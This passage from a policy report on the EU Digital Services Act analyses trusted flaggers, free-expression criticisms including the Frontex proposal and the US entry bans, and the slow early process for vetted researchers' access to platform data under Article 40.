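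The other explanation is that platforms gain little by making reporting easy. One interviewee argued that flaggers cost platforms revenue by getting content taken down, and another that platforms were passing their responsibility to unpaid outsiders. Sekwenz and colleagues add that a slow form on one platform takes up time that a flagger could have spent reporting to other platforms, so each platform benefits a little when reporting to the others is difficult.

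The scheme's newness does not explain every problem. If the interviewee's account is right, Meta's 20-link limit replaced a more convenient system. X replies quickly and to nearly everyone, so its reporting system evidently works, yet it removed less than a quarter of what e-Enfance reported. Jahangir, Vialle and Moses warned in May 2024 that a lack of standard reporting methods would hit poorly funded organisations hardest, and the interviewees described the same problem a year and a half later.

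But these facts may have other explanations. Meta may limit the number of links to keep its review queue manageable, and X may sincerely disagree with flaggers about the law. Platforms with better reporting channels also don't always remove more of what flaggers report. e-Enfance sorts platforms' reporting channels into six levels. The top level is for dedicated portals that track each notice, and the bottom is for sites with no working channel. Discord is in the top level and removed 45% of the items e-Enfance reported. Telegram is one level lower because flaggers cannot follow what happens to their notices, but it removed 81%.

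So far, early disorder looks like a good explanation for the slow start of many channels, and weak incentives a better one for the sites that ignore notices altogether. For the link limits and X's refusals the evidence is too thin to decide. Better data could settle much of this:

- **Results over several years.** If the problem is early disorder, waiting times for the same flagger on the same platform should fall in the reports for 2026 and 2027. Incentives would not change just because time passes.
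- **Paid and unpaid content.** A platform earns money directly from a scam advertisement but not from an ordinary post running the same scam. If it handles equally clear notices more slowly when they concern advertisements, revenue is a likely reason.
- **A second opinion on refusals.** Independent lawyers could assess a random sample of rejected notices without knowing which platform had rejected them. If they mostly sided with the platforms, the flaggers' accuracy would be the problem.
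- **Separate handling times.** Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, publishes the number of notices it receives from trusted flaggers and a median handling time. A median for trusted flaggers next to one for ordinary users, for the same type of content, would show whether priority exists in practice.

Even handling times need an agreed definition. Workshop participants could not agree whether to measure them from when a flagger sends a notice or from when the platform confirms receipt. The choice matters most for the slowest platforms, because some of them never send a confirmation.

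## Trusted flagging and freedom of expression

Critics of Article 22 call it censorship by proxy, meaning that the state lets a private company remove lawful speech and never has to justify the removal to a judge. They argue that platforms fear liability for illegal content and give extra weight to notices from organisations that a public authority has approved, so platforms remove some legal posts without a court reviewing them first.

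*On “Trusted” Flaggers* (Appelman and Leerssen, 2022) describes the critics' view as one of three in debates about such schemes. Supporters see flaggers as experts who know local languages and speak for groups that platforms overlook. Appelman and Leerssen add a third view, that the partnerships are largely a performance that makes platforms look inclusive.

### How well the premises hold up

The premise about liability is legally sound. A platform that ignores a clear notice can become liable for the item, while one that deletes a lawful post rarely faces consequences. Appelman and Leerssen add that a platform can blame the flagger if a removal turns out to be wrong. The DSA has since made careless removal slightly more burdensome by requiring platforms to give reasons and hear appeals. But fear of liability does not always determine how platforms respond, since pornography sites ignored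 most of HateAid's notices.

The evidence is mixed on whether platforms give more weight to notices from approved flaggers. Van de Kerkhof's *Article 22 Digital Services Act* cites an evaluation of the NetzDG, an earlier German law on illegal content in social networks. Platforms removed 18% of what specialised complaint bodies reported and 14% of what individuals reported, a gap he considers too small to suggest censorship. This is a weak test of Article 22 because the complaint bodies had no right to priority, and Google said it could not verify whether people who selected "reporting agency" on its form belonged to one.

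The EU's code of conduct on hate speech offers a closer comparison, because platforms that signed it gave some organisations special reporting channels. In the 2021 monitoring round, 1,306 of 4,353 notices went through those channels. According to Appelman and Leerssen, platforms were only slightly more likely to remove content after these notices than after notices from ordinary users.

The evidence from copyright suggests the opposite. A 2017 study that van de Kerkhof cites found that rights holders with privileged channels achieved much higher removal rates, often without significant review. Some platforms comply automatically and check afterwards, if at all. This is good evidence that platforms can stop examining notices from a source they trust. But strong liability rules and the enormous number of copyright notices give platforms a reason to automate. Neither applies to a charity that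 sends a few hundred notices a year, even if it has official status.

Hardly anyone has directly tested whether trusted flaggers cause platforms to remove lawful posts. Facebook removed 95% of what HateAid reported, but that rate doesn't show whether moderators checked the posts or whether the posts were lawful. Independent lawyers would have to examine a sample of removed posts to determine that, and platforms rarely disclose what they removed. EFF and ARTICLE 19 want the Commission to acknowledge "the risk and evidence" that platforms assess priority notices less thoroughly, but their submission cites no such evidence.

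In one set of cases, a platform did resist. The Dutch interior ministry used its trusted flagger access to Facebook and Twitter to report election disinformation for municipalities that struggled to reach the companies. Facebook did not act on the disinformation reports, though it did restore government officials' blocked accounts when the ministry asked. Van de Kerkhof concludes, from only five requests, that worries about automatic compliance may be overstated where the law is unclear.

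The last premise, that no court looks at the post first, is also true of ordinary users' reports and of removals by platforms' own software, so on its own it is a weak objection to trusted flaggers. The lack of court review matters more when the flagger is a public body. Under European human rights law, a state that restricts speech needs a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and the restriction must be necessary in a democratic society. A ministry's notice may get a post removed without anyone applying those tests.

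### What the safeguards leave open

The DSA's defenders reply that platforms need not remove what a trusted flagger reports. ACM, the Dutch coordinator, tells applicants the same. Trusted flaggers must also report yearly and can lose their status, and users can appeal platforms' decisions. Van de Kerkhof adds that a platform can stop processing notices from anyone who frequently sends manifestly unfounded ones.

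Under the older voluntary schemes, users had no comparable way to get a decision reversed, and often nobody outside the company knew who the flaggers were. Appelman and Leerssen report that YouTube made its flaggers sign non-disclosure agreements. Because the voluntary schemes can continue alongside Article 22, abolishing the article would leave users with the less transparent system.

Users can contest a removal, but they cannot hold a trusted flagger to account unless the platform discloses the flagger's involvement, as the Commission recommends in its draft advice.

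A more serious gap arises when platforms remove posts under their own rules. Van de Kerkhof describes a flagger that reports a post as illegal hate speech. The platform removes it, the user appeals, and the platform finds that the post was legal but broke its terms of service, so it stays down. The flagger was wrong about the law, but the user's complaint failed and so doesn't count against the flagger. This could happen often, since Facebook cited its own rules for nearly all the items it removed after HateAid's notices. Most of those items may well have been illegal too, but the records don't show whether they were.

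The threat of losing the status is also weakened because coordinators generally judge whether an applicant is objective by its successful notices, which platforms have little interest in disputing. A platform that accepts notices too readily makes a careless flagger look accurate. Whether users can challenge the award of the status depends on each country's administrative law, and a challenge is harder when the flagger is based abroad.

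Van de Kerkhof gives a hypothetical example of how this could affect people in other countries. A 2021 Hungarian law banned LGBT-related content in advertising. A Hungarian flagger could report such an advertisement, and an inattentive platform might remove it across the EU, although it is legal almost everywhere. Blocking it only in Hungary would avoid that, but would leave open whether the Hungarian law itself complied with EU law, which neither a flagger nor a content moderator is well placed to judge.

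### Public bodies and paragraph 31

Police forces were flagging posts long before the DSA. Special units "refer" content to platforms as a possible breach of the platforms' own terms, which avoids the need for a binding order. Appelman and Leerssen note that Europol, the EU's police agency, made 26,262 referrals in 2019, and that its remit had by then grown from terrorism to include content promoting illegal immigration services. They think platforms treat police reports with particular care because of the power the police hold, even without a formal right to priority.

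Courts outside the EU have struggled with cases about government flagging. Israel's Supreme Court held that flags from a police cyber unit were acts of the state and needed a legal basis. But it found that a flag directly violated free expression only if it caused the platform to give up its own judgement, and the claimants had no evidence that the unit's flags had affected protected speech. In 2024 the US Supreme Court dismissed a case about White House requests to remove Covid-19 misinformation because the people who sued could not show that the requests had harmed them, and so had no standing. When van de Kerkhof wrote in 2025, no EU court had ruled on trusted flaggers and free expression.

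Under paragraph 31 of the Commission's draft guidelines, a national court or administrative authority should not be a trusted flagger if it can order platforms to act against specific illegal content under Article 9 of the DSA. One of its departments could still qualify if it had "sufficient management and operational autonomy" and could not issue such orders itself.

Jahangir quotes two examples from the draft. In the example of good practice, a coordinator turns down a market surveillance authority because platforms might be "unable to distinguish the capacity in which such an authority is acting". In the example of poor practice, a platform treats notices from an autonomous department as if they were orders.

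EFF and ARTICLE 19 support the paragraph and want coordinators to go further and generally refuse trusted flagger status to law enforcement authorities, whether or not those authorities can issue orders. They also ask for warnings about organisations unduly close to government. They do not oppose trusted flagging itself. They acknowledge the important role of civil society groups in reporting illegal content and human rights abuses, and ask the Commission to protect these groups from abusive campaigns.

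The Global Network Initiative finds paragraph 31 too weak. A police unit that cannot issue orders may still be investigating the person whose post it reports. The draft also does not explain how much autonomy is "sufficient". The organisation would admit only authorities that cannot issue orders, exclude all law enforcement and make other government flaggers reapply every two years. It also wants platforms to publish separate acceptance and rejection figures for government flaggers.

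Those figures would show whether platforms defer more to the state than to charities. Both courts and administrative authorities can issue Article 9 orders, so the Global Network Initiative overstates its case a little when it says that they require judicial oversight. But these orders do have safeguards that notices lack, including a stated legal basis and information about how to challenge them.

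A strict reading of paragraph 31 might also affect existing flaggers. Financial supervisors in Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Portugal are already trusted flaggers, and any that can order content removed would be in much the same position as the market surveillance authority in the example. Most people would probably accept a central bank reporting investment scams, but the risk to free expression is greater when a public body reports political speech or criticism of its own work.

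### The Frontex proposal

On 27 October 2026 the Commission proposed making Frontex, the EU's border agency, a trusted flagger. No EU agency or law enforcement body has that status so far. According to Jahangir, the proposal would set up an Online Monitoring and Response Centre inside Frontex to monitor public posts on subjects including unauthorised border crossings, migrant smuggling, violence at borders, and disinformation and other "hybrid" threats.

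The centre would report illegal content to platforms and seek trusted flagger status. Frontex could also ask national authorities to issue removal orders or demand information about individual users, and it could work with authorities outside the EU to respond to content it finds.

The Commission argues that smugglers use social media to organise crossings and are adapting quickly. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU plans to let Frontex monitor social media and flag posts*, cites Politico's reporting that social media played a central role when thousands of migrants crossed into Ceuta, a Spanish exclave in North Africa, within a few hours in July. Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat in the European Parliament, accepts that removing smugglers' advertisements is legitimate, but he objects to the broad monitoring, which he says would place online speech "under a border agency's watch". Frontex abandoned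 a 2019 tender for similar monitoring after criticism over privacy.

In a November letter, 28 organisations asked the Commission to withdraw the plan (Electronic Frontier Foundation, *Civil Society Letter Urges Commission to Withdraw Proposal Giving Frontex Powers*, 2026). They argue that platforms will inevitably treat notices from Frontex as "proxy takedown orders", and they doubt that national authorities would stay independent when an EU agency asks them to act. Gullo (2026), in *European Commission Plan to Give Frontex Trusted Flagger Status Is A Threat*, also objects to Frontex in particular, calling it a law enforcement agency that has failed to safeguard people's human rights. Asha Allen of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe told Jahangir that the proposal contradicts the Commission's own draft guidelines.

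The Commission says it has respected the distinction between notices and orders, since platforms would still decide what to do with a notice from Frontex. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said Frontex would have to apply for trusted flagger status, but told reporters she expected regulators to approve it because of its "special expertise".

Paragraph 31 may not rule Frontex out if read literally, because it concerns national authorities that can issue orders, and Frontex is an EU agency that could only request them. But the reason behind the paragraph still applies, because a platform that rejects a notice from Frontex knows that the agency can ask a national authority for an order against the same post. The confusion the Commission warned about in May is therefore quite likely, even if Frontex stays within its powers.

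Frontex has its headquarters in Warsaw, so the Polish coordinator would presumably decide on its application, and it is supposed to do so independently. Refusing will be harder now that Virkkunen, a senior member of the Commission, has publicly predicted approval.

The Commission has also not shown why Frontex needs trusted flagger status. Anyone can report a smuggler's advertisement through the ordinary mechanism, and Frontex could ask for an order in urgent cases. The status would mainly add speed. Much disinformation is legal, so Frontex could not properly report it under Article 22. A plan limited to smugglers' advertisements, without the power to request orders, would meet most of the objections to the combined role.

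### The political dispute over flaggers

In Germany the argument began with the country's first trusted flagger. In October 2024 the Bundesnetzagentur, the German coordinator, gave the status to REspect!, a reporting centre run by a youth foundation in Baden-Württemberg. The agency's president, Klaus Müller, announced that platforms could now remove illegal content, hate and fake news very quickly and without bureaucratic hurdles. Critics, including the liberal politician Wolfgang Kubicki, saw this as state censorship, because hateful and false statements are often legal in Germany and REspect! received public money. The agency later clarified that it had meant only illegal content.

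The critics had a fair point about the announcement, because it suggested that a flagger could have lawful opinions removed, a power that Article 22 does not give. Their concern about public money is stronger. Article 22 requires flaggers to be independent of platforms but does not mention governments. Under the draft guidelines, coordinators should check that applicants are free from political influence, but the Global Network Initiative complains that the guidelines do not explain what this means in practice. The proposed template for yearly reports covers independence from platforms but not from governments. Adding a question about government funding and control would be a simple improvement.

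Similar criticism came from outside Germany in September 2025, when more than 50 European organisations objected to what they saw as the "activist role" of trusted flaggers, according to ADF International's *EU ignores free speech concerns in review of censorial Digital Services Act* (2025). ADF International is a conservative Christian legal group that campaigns against the DSA. It complains that the Commission's November 2025 review of the law called the DSA "content-agnostic" and gave no substantive reply to the charge of censorship by proxy. Calling the DSA content-agnostic is a weak answer, because a law can treat all illegal content alike and still lead platforms to remove too much.

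The fullest American version of the criticism is *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II*, a House Judiciary Committee staff report of 3 February 2026. The committee's Republican chairman, Jim Jordan, had subpoenaed ten technology companies for their communications with European officials. Staff argue that the Commission spent a decade pressing platforms to change their worldwide rules, first through supposedly voluntary codes and then through the DSA. They say this pressure also determines what Americans can post and read, because most big platforms apply one set of rules everywhere.

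Some of the documents support the committee's claims. TikTok's internal papers describe changes to its global guidelines as "mainly related to compliance" with the DSA, and Google staff wrote that they didn't "really have a choice" about joining the voluntary initiatives. An EU handbook for moderators covered lawful material such as political satire and populist rhetoric. The documents are much weaker evidence for the committee's larger claim that the Commission can now comprehensively suppress narratives that threaten it.

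The argument about global rules matters most for trusted flaggers. If Facebook removes a post under its own standards after a notice from Germany, people in Ohio will normally lose access to it too. The committee's staff consider country-by-country moderation intrusive, because platforms would need to know where users are, and ineffective, because users can disguise their location. But for some of the items HateAid flagged, platforms blocked access only in Germany, so local removal is clearly possible. Article 22 does not require companies to remove content worldwide because it is illegal in one country.

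By then the dispute had reached individual flaggers. In December 2025, after the Commission fined X, the US government barred five people from entering the country, according to Multinationales' *Inside the far right network targeting Europe's digital rules*. They were Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and four members of organisations that combat hate speech, including Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon, who lead HateAid. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the five of organised efforts to make American platforms suppress American opinions.

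HateAid's published record as a trusted flagger does not look like such a campaign, since most of its notices concerned content that violated the rights of specific individuals. But HateAid also campaigns for stricter enforcement of the DSA, and the US complaint was about influence on platforms in general. Someone who considers that influence excessive could still find an entry ban a strange response from a government defending free speech, since lobbying for a law is itself expression.

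EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, condemned the American pressure on its members and allies three days after the committee's report. The American entry bans add a personal risk to work that is often unpaid. European governments would have to provide the protection that EFF and ARTICLE 19 requested for civil society flaggers, but no coordinator can lift the bans.

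## How vetted researchers ask for internal platform data

Article 40(4) of the DSA lets vetted researchers ask very large platforms and search engines for unpublished data, provided they use it to study systemic risks in the EU or the company's measures against those risks. Researchers had to wait for detailed rules before they could use Article 40(4). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure. It took effect on 29 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data* (2025).

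AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, applied that same week. It explains in *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* that it had already sent a request in February 2024, about chatbots and the European Parliament elections, because it expected the rules to apply by then. The rules did not apply until 20 months later.

Its new request concerned AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries that Google began placing above its search results in Germany and other EU countries in 2025. AlgorithmWatch fears that people will read the summary and never visit the news sites behind it, which rely on visitors to fund their reporting. According to its press release, AlgorithmWatch asked how many people go on to a website after a search and how many stay on Google and read the overview. Google can count the searches that end without a click, while a newspaper can count only its own visitors.

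### From the data catalogue to a decision

Each very large service must publish a data catalogue so that researchers have some idea of what data it holds before they ask for any. The catalogue describes the data, its structure and how researchers might access it securely. It should cover data related to the risks the company found in its own yearly assessment, and the company must keep it up to date. The catalogue doesn't have to be complete, and researchers can request data that it leaves out.

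In a September talk, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, called the first catalogues underdeveloped and highly superficial, according to notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search* (Bruns, 2026). She also said that outsiders understand search engine data much less well than social network data, which makes a request like AlgorithmWatch's particularly hard to write.

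Researchers apply through the DSA data access portal, which the Commission runs. Each application covers one service, so a team that wants to compare TikTok, Instagram and YouTube has to submit three.

The team can send its application to the coordinator of establishment or to the coordinator in the country of its research organisation. That second coordinator gives an initial opinion and forwards the file, but the coordinator of establishment makes the decision. AlgorithmWatch applied through the German coordinator, but the final decision belongs to the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, because Google has its EU base in Ireland. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14* points out that researchers outside the EU can apply too, because only the risks they study have to be in the EU.

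Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA*, a guide to frequently asked questions, lists seven conditions. Applicants must show that:

1. they are affiliated to a research organisation;
2. they are independent from commercial interests;
3. they have disclosed who funds the research;
4. they can keep the data secure and confidential and protect personal data;
5. the data and the period of access are necessary for the research and proportionate to it;
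6. the research will contribute to understanding systemic risks and assessing the measures against them;
7. they will publish their results free of charge within a reasonable time.

The first condition excludes freelance journalists and most companies, but a civil society organisation can qualify if it carries out scientific research in support of a public-interest mission. AlgorithmWatch presumably relies on this. The second condition requires applicants to have no commercial interests, even disclosed ones, although the delegated regulation counts only interests relevant to the project.

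The fourth and fifth conditions require the most paperwork. Applicants who want personal data must name their legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and show that they have assessed the risks to the people concerned. They must also describe the safeguards they will use. If the data is available elsewhere, they must explain why that source is inadequate, for example because it is unreliable.

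The security an applicant needs depends on the data requested. The DSA text reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* refers to security requirements "corresponding to each request". AlgorithmWatch's question could be answered with totals that identify nobody, so its request should need far less protection than one for individual users' search histories.

Within 80 working days of an application's submission, the coordinator of establishment must either send the company a reasoned request or tell the lead researcher why it has not done so. It may consult independent experts and data protection authorities. In justified cases it can take longer if it gives reasons and a new date, and the regulation sets no limit on the extension. If the researcher applies through the home coordinator first, the time spent on the initial opinion counts toward the 80 days.

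### What the company can contest

In a reasoned request, the coordinator tells the company which data to provide, by when, how and for how long. The coordinator also publishes a summary on the portal so that other researchers can learn from successful applications.

The company then has 15 days to seek an amendment, which it can do on only two grounds. The first is that it does not have access to the data. Google might argue that it records when an overview appears and whether the user clicks on a link, but cannot tell whether anyone read the text. The coordinator would have to consider whether Google had given evidence for this and whether the obstacle was permanent.

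The second ground is that providing access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of the service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. Google could say that competitors would learn a lot from its click rates. The coordinator would consider how likely and serious the harm was, and whether the access conditions already reduced it. The recitals to the delegated regulation state that commercial considerations should not automatically lead to a refusal, though they may justify stricter conditions. The coordinator might, for example, let AlgorithmWatch analyse exact figures on a protected system but take away only percentages.

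A company cannot refuse a reasoned request simply by saying that the GDPR forbids it to share the data, because user privacy is not a separate ground for refusal. The coordinator examines privacy when vetting the researchers, and the regulation specifies that Article 40(4) creates a legal obligation that allows companies to process personal data under the GDPR to meet such a request.

A company that seeks an amendment must also propose another way to provide access, or other data that would serve the research. Under Article 40(6), the coordinator has 15 days to rule on the proposal. If the company disagrees with the ruling, it can ask for mediation at its own expense. Under the regulation, an independent mediator handles the dispute between the company and the coordinator, although AlgorithmWatch's press release describes coordinators as mediating between companies and researchers. The coordinator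 can decline to take part and decides whether to invite the researcher, and its ruling stands if mediation fails.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on the application | Coordinator of establishment | 80 working days from submission, longer with reasons |
| Request for an amendment | Company | 15 days from receiving the reasoned request |
| Ruling on the amendment | Coordinator of establishment | 15 days |
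| Request for mediation | Company | 5 working days from the ruling |
| Choice of mediator and start of mediation | Company and coordinator | 20 working days from the mediation request |
| Mediation | Company, coordinator and anyone the coordinator invites | 40 working days at most |
| Notice that access has begun or ended | Company | 3 working days |

If every step takes the full time allowed, about eight months pass between the application and the end of mediation, excluding extensions. The company can also go to court at any point. The law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* advises companies based in Ireland that they may have to appeal quickly against the reasoned request itself if they think a researcher is entitled to no data at all. The firm expects case law to develop fast.

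### Working with the data

The coordinator decides how researchers get access. The company might send them files through a secure connection or put the data in a secure processing environment, a protected computer system where researchers can analyse the data but not remove it. The company or a third party can run this system. Its operator must document that each researcher has an individual login and can see only the approved data, that the system logs every access, and that it has enough computing power for the project.

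Some of the rules protect researchers. The company must supply the codebooks and other documents they need to understand the data. Otherwise, it could hand over a table with unlabelled columns and claim to have complied. The company also cannot forbid standard analytical tools or make researchers delete data early unless the reasoned request says so.

According to the Irish guide, researchers may use the data only for the approved project and may not show it to anyone outside the approved team, including peer reviewers. A team that adds a member or needs more time must submit a new application.

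These restrictions are awkward for long projects, because people change jobs and plans change. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO, 2024) piloted the process before the Commission adopted the rules, and one of its four main findings was that researchers need a way to update their applications. The final rules contain no procedure for changing the members of a team, and according to the Irish guide, the portal has no function for it either.

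Coordinators continue to supervise researchers after they receive the data, and Matheson notes that coordinators can end access if a researcher no longer meets the conditions.

### A refused request for TikTok data

In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi describe their team's failed application. The team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities, wanted to study political content on TikTok that people had been paid to make or that earned money. In Romania's 2024 presidential election, hidden influencer marketing and political livestreams seemed to have given some candidates an unfair advantage. The Commission opened an investigation into TikTok and election risks in December 2024.

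The team asked for public posts from particular accounts and with particular hashtags, which were hard to collect because of faults in TikTok's research tools. It also asked for non-public data, including records of how users had shared videos outside TikTok, content that users had reported, and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules. The researchers planned to measure the risks from paid political content, examine how openly people disclosed it, and study how TikTok and its users applied the platform's rules.

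They applied through the Dutch coordinator, ACM, on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. On 19 February 2026, about 80 working days later, the Irish coordinator told them it had refused the application. They had met only two of the seven conditions. According to the refusal, they had not:

- proved that they qualified as vetted researchers;
- explained their independence from commercial interests in enough detail;
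- shown that they could meet the security and confidentiality requirements;
- justified the data and time frames they had asked for;
- explained what they would publish and how they would protect personal data when doing so.

The remaining requirements are the disclosure of funding and the link to systemic risk. The Irish coordinator therefore seems to have found the subject suitable but objected to how the team planned to do the research and to the evidence it provided.

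The first failure was partly accidental. The researchers worked full time at universities, which should have been easy to prove, but they submitted documents in a language the Irish authority does not use. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* now states that it will assess only documents in English or Irish. A translation would have solved the problem. Ireland's *Broadcasting Act 2009*, in the Law Reform Commission's text, lets the coordinator ask an applicant for more information before it decides, but Goanta and Iamnitchi don't mention any such request. By September, according to Bruns's notes, coordinators were asking applicants several rounds of questions, so a missing translation may no longer cause an application to fail.

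The objection about independence is harder to assess. The recitals to the delegated regulation suggest that a declaration could be enough, but the Irish coordinator wanted applicants to elaborate. The team was studying influencer marketing, so it was reasonable to ask whether any members had worked with the industry, but the coordinator could have asked them directly.

Goanta and Iamnitchi conclude from the remaining failures that an application under Article 40(4) must meet a different standard from a grant application. They had written their security and data plans to the standard that had won them research grants, and the Irish coordinator did not consider that sufficient. Unlike a grant application, which goes mainly to other academics, an Article 40(4) application asks a public authority to issue a legal demand. The company can challenge that demand in court, so the authority needs evidence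 that would stand up there.

Because they had gone to ACM, they also wrongly assumed that Dutch administrative law would protect them. ACM's opinion was not binding, and the only formal decision was made in Ireland under Irish law. A researcher who wants to challenge a refusal may therefore need a lawyer in a country where neither they nor their university has any contacts.

The two therefore advise researchers to treat an application as coming from the whole institution, and to involve its data protection officer, security specialists, data managers and lawyers from the start. Few researchers know all these people, and the specialists will need time to learn the procedure. A project with several universities also needs contracts that settle who is liable if data leaks. A large university can probably manage this, but a small civil society group may not have the staff.

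Two of the three researchers had taken part in a European Research Council pilot on data access under Article 40, so inexperience does not fully explain the refusal. Goanta and Iamnitchi think they applied too soon, before the authorities had published much guidance. MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported the publication of the Irish guidance on 20 February, a day after the refusal.

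They are generous about this, writing that incomplete applications waste space in a long queue and that Europeans would rightly be disappointed if researchers could get such sensitive data without strict checks. But the authorities are at least partly responsible, because they began accepting applications before telling applicants what to include.

### The first year without an approval

Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most asked for data from social media platforms, and their subjects included illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. A Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access, but national regulators were getting closer to granting it after a difficult start (Brandstätter, *First research requests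 to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026).

Four months later, no application had been approved, according to Bruns's notes of 16 September. By then the standard 80 working days had passed for all 49 applications, so coordinators must have refused each one, extended its deadline or missed the deadline. No approval appears to have become public between then and early December. An approval would be hard to overlook, because the coordinator has to publish a summary of every reasoned request on the portal.

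There is no equivalent public list of refusals. The *DSA40 Data Access Tracker*, a survey, collects researchers' reports of successful, unsuccessful and pending requests. Participation is voluntary, so the survey can reveal individual cases but cannot provide a reliable refusal rate. It also covers requests for public data, which researchers send directly to the companies, and some of which have succeeded.

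AlgorithmWatch does not appear to have received Google's figures on website visits. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, wrote on 4 September that the organisation was "already using its Article 40(4) vetted-researcher access" to investigate AI Overviews. This is almost certainly wrong. AlgorithmWatch reported only that it had sent a request to the German coordinator, and according to Bruns's notes, nobody had been approved 12 days after the article. Vermeulen and Lemoine may have meant that AlgorithmWatch was using the procedure to request access.

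Much of the delay probably comes from Ireland, whose coordinator decides on requests to most of the largest services. The Irish coordinator expects many applications, so it encourages researchers in the EU to apply through their home coordinators. This may help catch obvious mistakes, but it doesn't save much work, because the Irish coordinator still has to assess each file in full. The TikTok application failed because of the language of its documents, even though ACM was involved.

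Coimisiún na Meán's *Assistant Director, Vetted Researchers* (2025), a job advertisement from December, offered a manager an 18-month contract. Researchers' first applications for data had arrived more than a month earlier. The authority had grown from 40 to 200 people in its first two years and planned to exceed 300, but most of its staff do other work because it also regulates broadcasting and other media.

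A shortage of staff is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since forty-nine applications in nearly seven months is not an enormous number, even if most of them ended up in Dublin. The coordinator also has a reason to be cautious, because the first reasoned request may well end up in court and companies have far more money for lawsuits than universities do. A regulator that expects a lawsuit will want the first application it approves to withstand one. This would explain the several rounds of questions, although nobody at the authority has publicly given it as the reason.

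The Commission can act against companies that fail to provide data, but it has had nothing to enforce so far because no company is known to have received a reasoned request. The coordinators' workload may grow from January 2027, when researchers can start asking OpenAI for data about ChatGPT.

### What counts as data

Neither the DSA nor the delegated regulation defines "data". Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that companies benefit from this gap. They tend to treat data as sets of numbers that they have already aggregated and anonymised. Many scholars in the humanities and social sciences use the word much more broadly, and for them a policy document or a single conversation can be data.

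The recitals to the delegated regulation support the broader reading. Their examples include records of what individual users saw, advertising prices, archives of moderated content and the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a feature to different users. They also mention changelogs, which record changes to a moderation system. A changelog is mostly text and describes the company's decisions rather than its users, so "data" cannot mean only statistics about users. The Irish guide likewise says that researchers may request any type of data if they meet the conditions.

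But recitals only help to interpret a law and do not create duties, so a company can still dispute which data it must provide. For example, TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules arguably fall under data on moderation "systems and processes", which the recitals mention, but TikTok could reply that instructions to staff are documents, not data. The refusal of the Dutch team's request did not settle the question.

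Data that a company would first have to produce raises a different problem. Google has records of searches and clicks, but it may not have a table comparing website visits with and without an AI Overview. In that case, it might argue that it has no access to these figures because they do not exist. AlgorithmWatch could then ask for the underlying records, but it would receive far more personal information than it needs and have to meet much stricter security requirements. A narrow definition of data can thus be worse for users' privacy than a broad one, so it would make sense for coordinators to treat simple calculations from existing records as data the company has.

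According to Bruns's notes, companies also disagree about which data is public, which affects the procedure a researcher has to use. The Irish coordinator expects applicants to check first whether public data would meet their needs, but the delegated regulation allows vetted researchers to request data that is available elsewhere if they can justify the request. Faulty research tools, like those the Dutch team encountered at TikTok, are a plausible justification.

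### How strict the vetting should be

Careful vetting matters because some of this data is sensitive. A record of everything a person watched and shared over a year may show their politics, health or sexuality, even without a name. Data is not automatically safe with academics. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a political consultancy obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a quiz app that an academic had built. Companies also have legitimate secrets, since detailed knowledge of a ranking system could help competitors or people who want to manipulate it.

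The European Board for Digital Services wants the process to balance research against users' privacy and companies' legitimate interests. According to Bruns's notes, when the Commission was preparing the rules, platforms argued that researchers would handle sensitive data negligently, although the same companies regularly sell such data. These sales undermine their claim that the data is too sensitive to share with anyone. Researchers may still need checks, because a company that sells data can choose what to sell and to whom.

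The drawbacks of strict vetting are easier to see so far. The Dutch team applied almost a year after the Romanian election and learned four months later that it would get no data. AI Overviews changed while AlgorithmWatch was preparing its request. In September 2025, AlgorithmWatch's tests easily produced overviews about German politics, some of which named Olaf Scholz as chancellor months after he had left office. By late October, such overviews had become less common. A study that starts a year later can still use old records if Google has kept them, but its findings may come too late to influence the product's design.

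Strict confidentiality also makes mistakes harder to find. If reviewers cannot see the data, they have to trust the researchers' analysis, and a second team needs its own approval to repeat the study. Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest new forms of peer review for very sensitive research. Reviewers could, for instance, work inside the same secure environment as the researchers, but the Irish guide does not currently allow reviewers to see the data.

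Most of these burdens would shrink if coordinators matched their security requirements to the risk of each request. Requests for individual viewing histories should face the full set of checks. Requests for aggregate figures, such as the share of Google searches that lead to a website visit, could be approved with a short security plan and no secure environment. The DSA already allows this, because it ties the security requirements to the data in each request. Bruns's notes list ISO 27001 and 27002, two international information security standards, among the requirements for applicants. The delegated regulation mentions neither, and coordinators have little reason to apply them in full to aggregate figures.

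Coordinators could also publish their refusals. They now have to publish a summary only when an application succeeds, and they send the reasons for a refusal only to the lead researcher. No application is known to have succeeded, so applicants have learned mostly from people like Goanta and Iamnitchi, who have described their own mistakes in public. A short anonymised summary of each refusal would help later applicants avoid failing for the same reasons, without revealing personal data or trade secrets.

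## Researchers' right to public platform data

Article 40(12) of the DSA covers publicly visible data on very large platforms and search engines, such as posts, comments and like counts. Finding a network of fake accounts among a million posts on X takes software, and the platform controls software's access to its pages. The provision therefore requires companies to give researchers public data "without undue delay", and in real time where technically possible. It has applied since 2023, about two years before the procedure for non-public data took effect.

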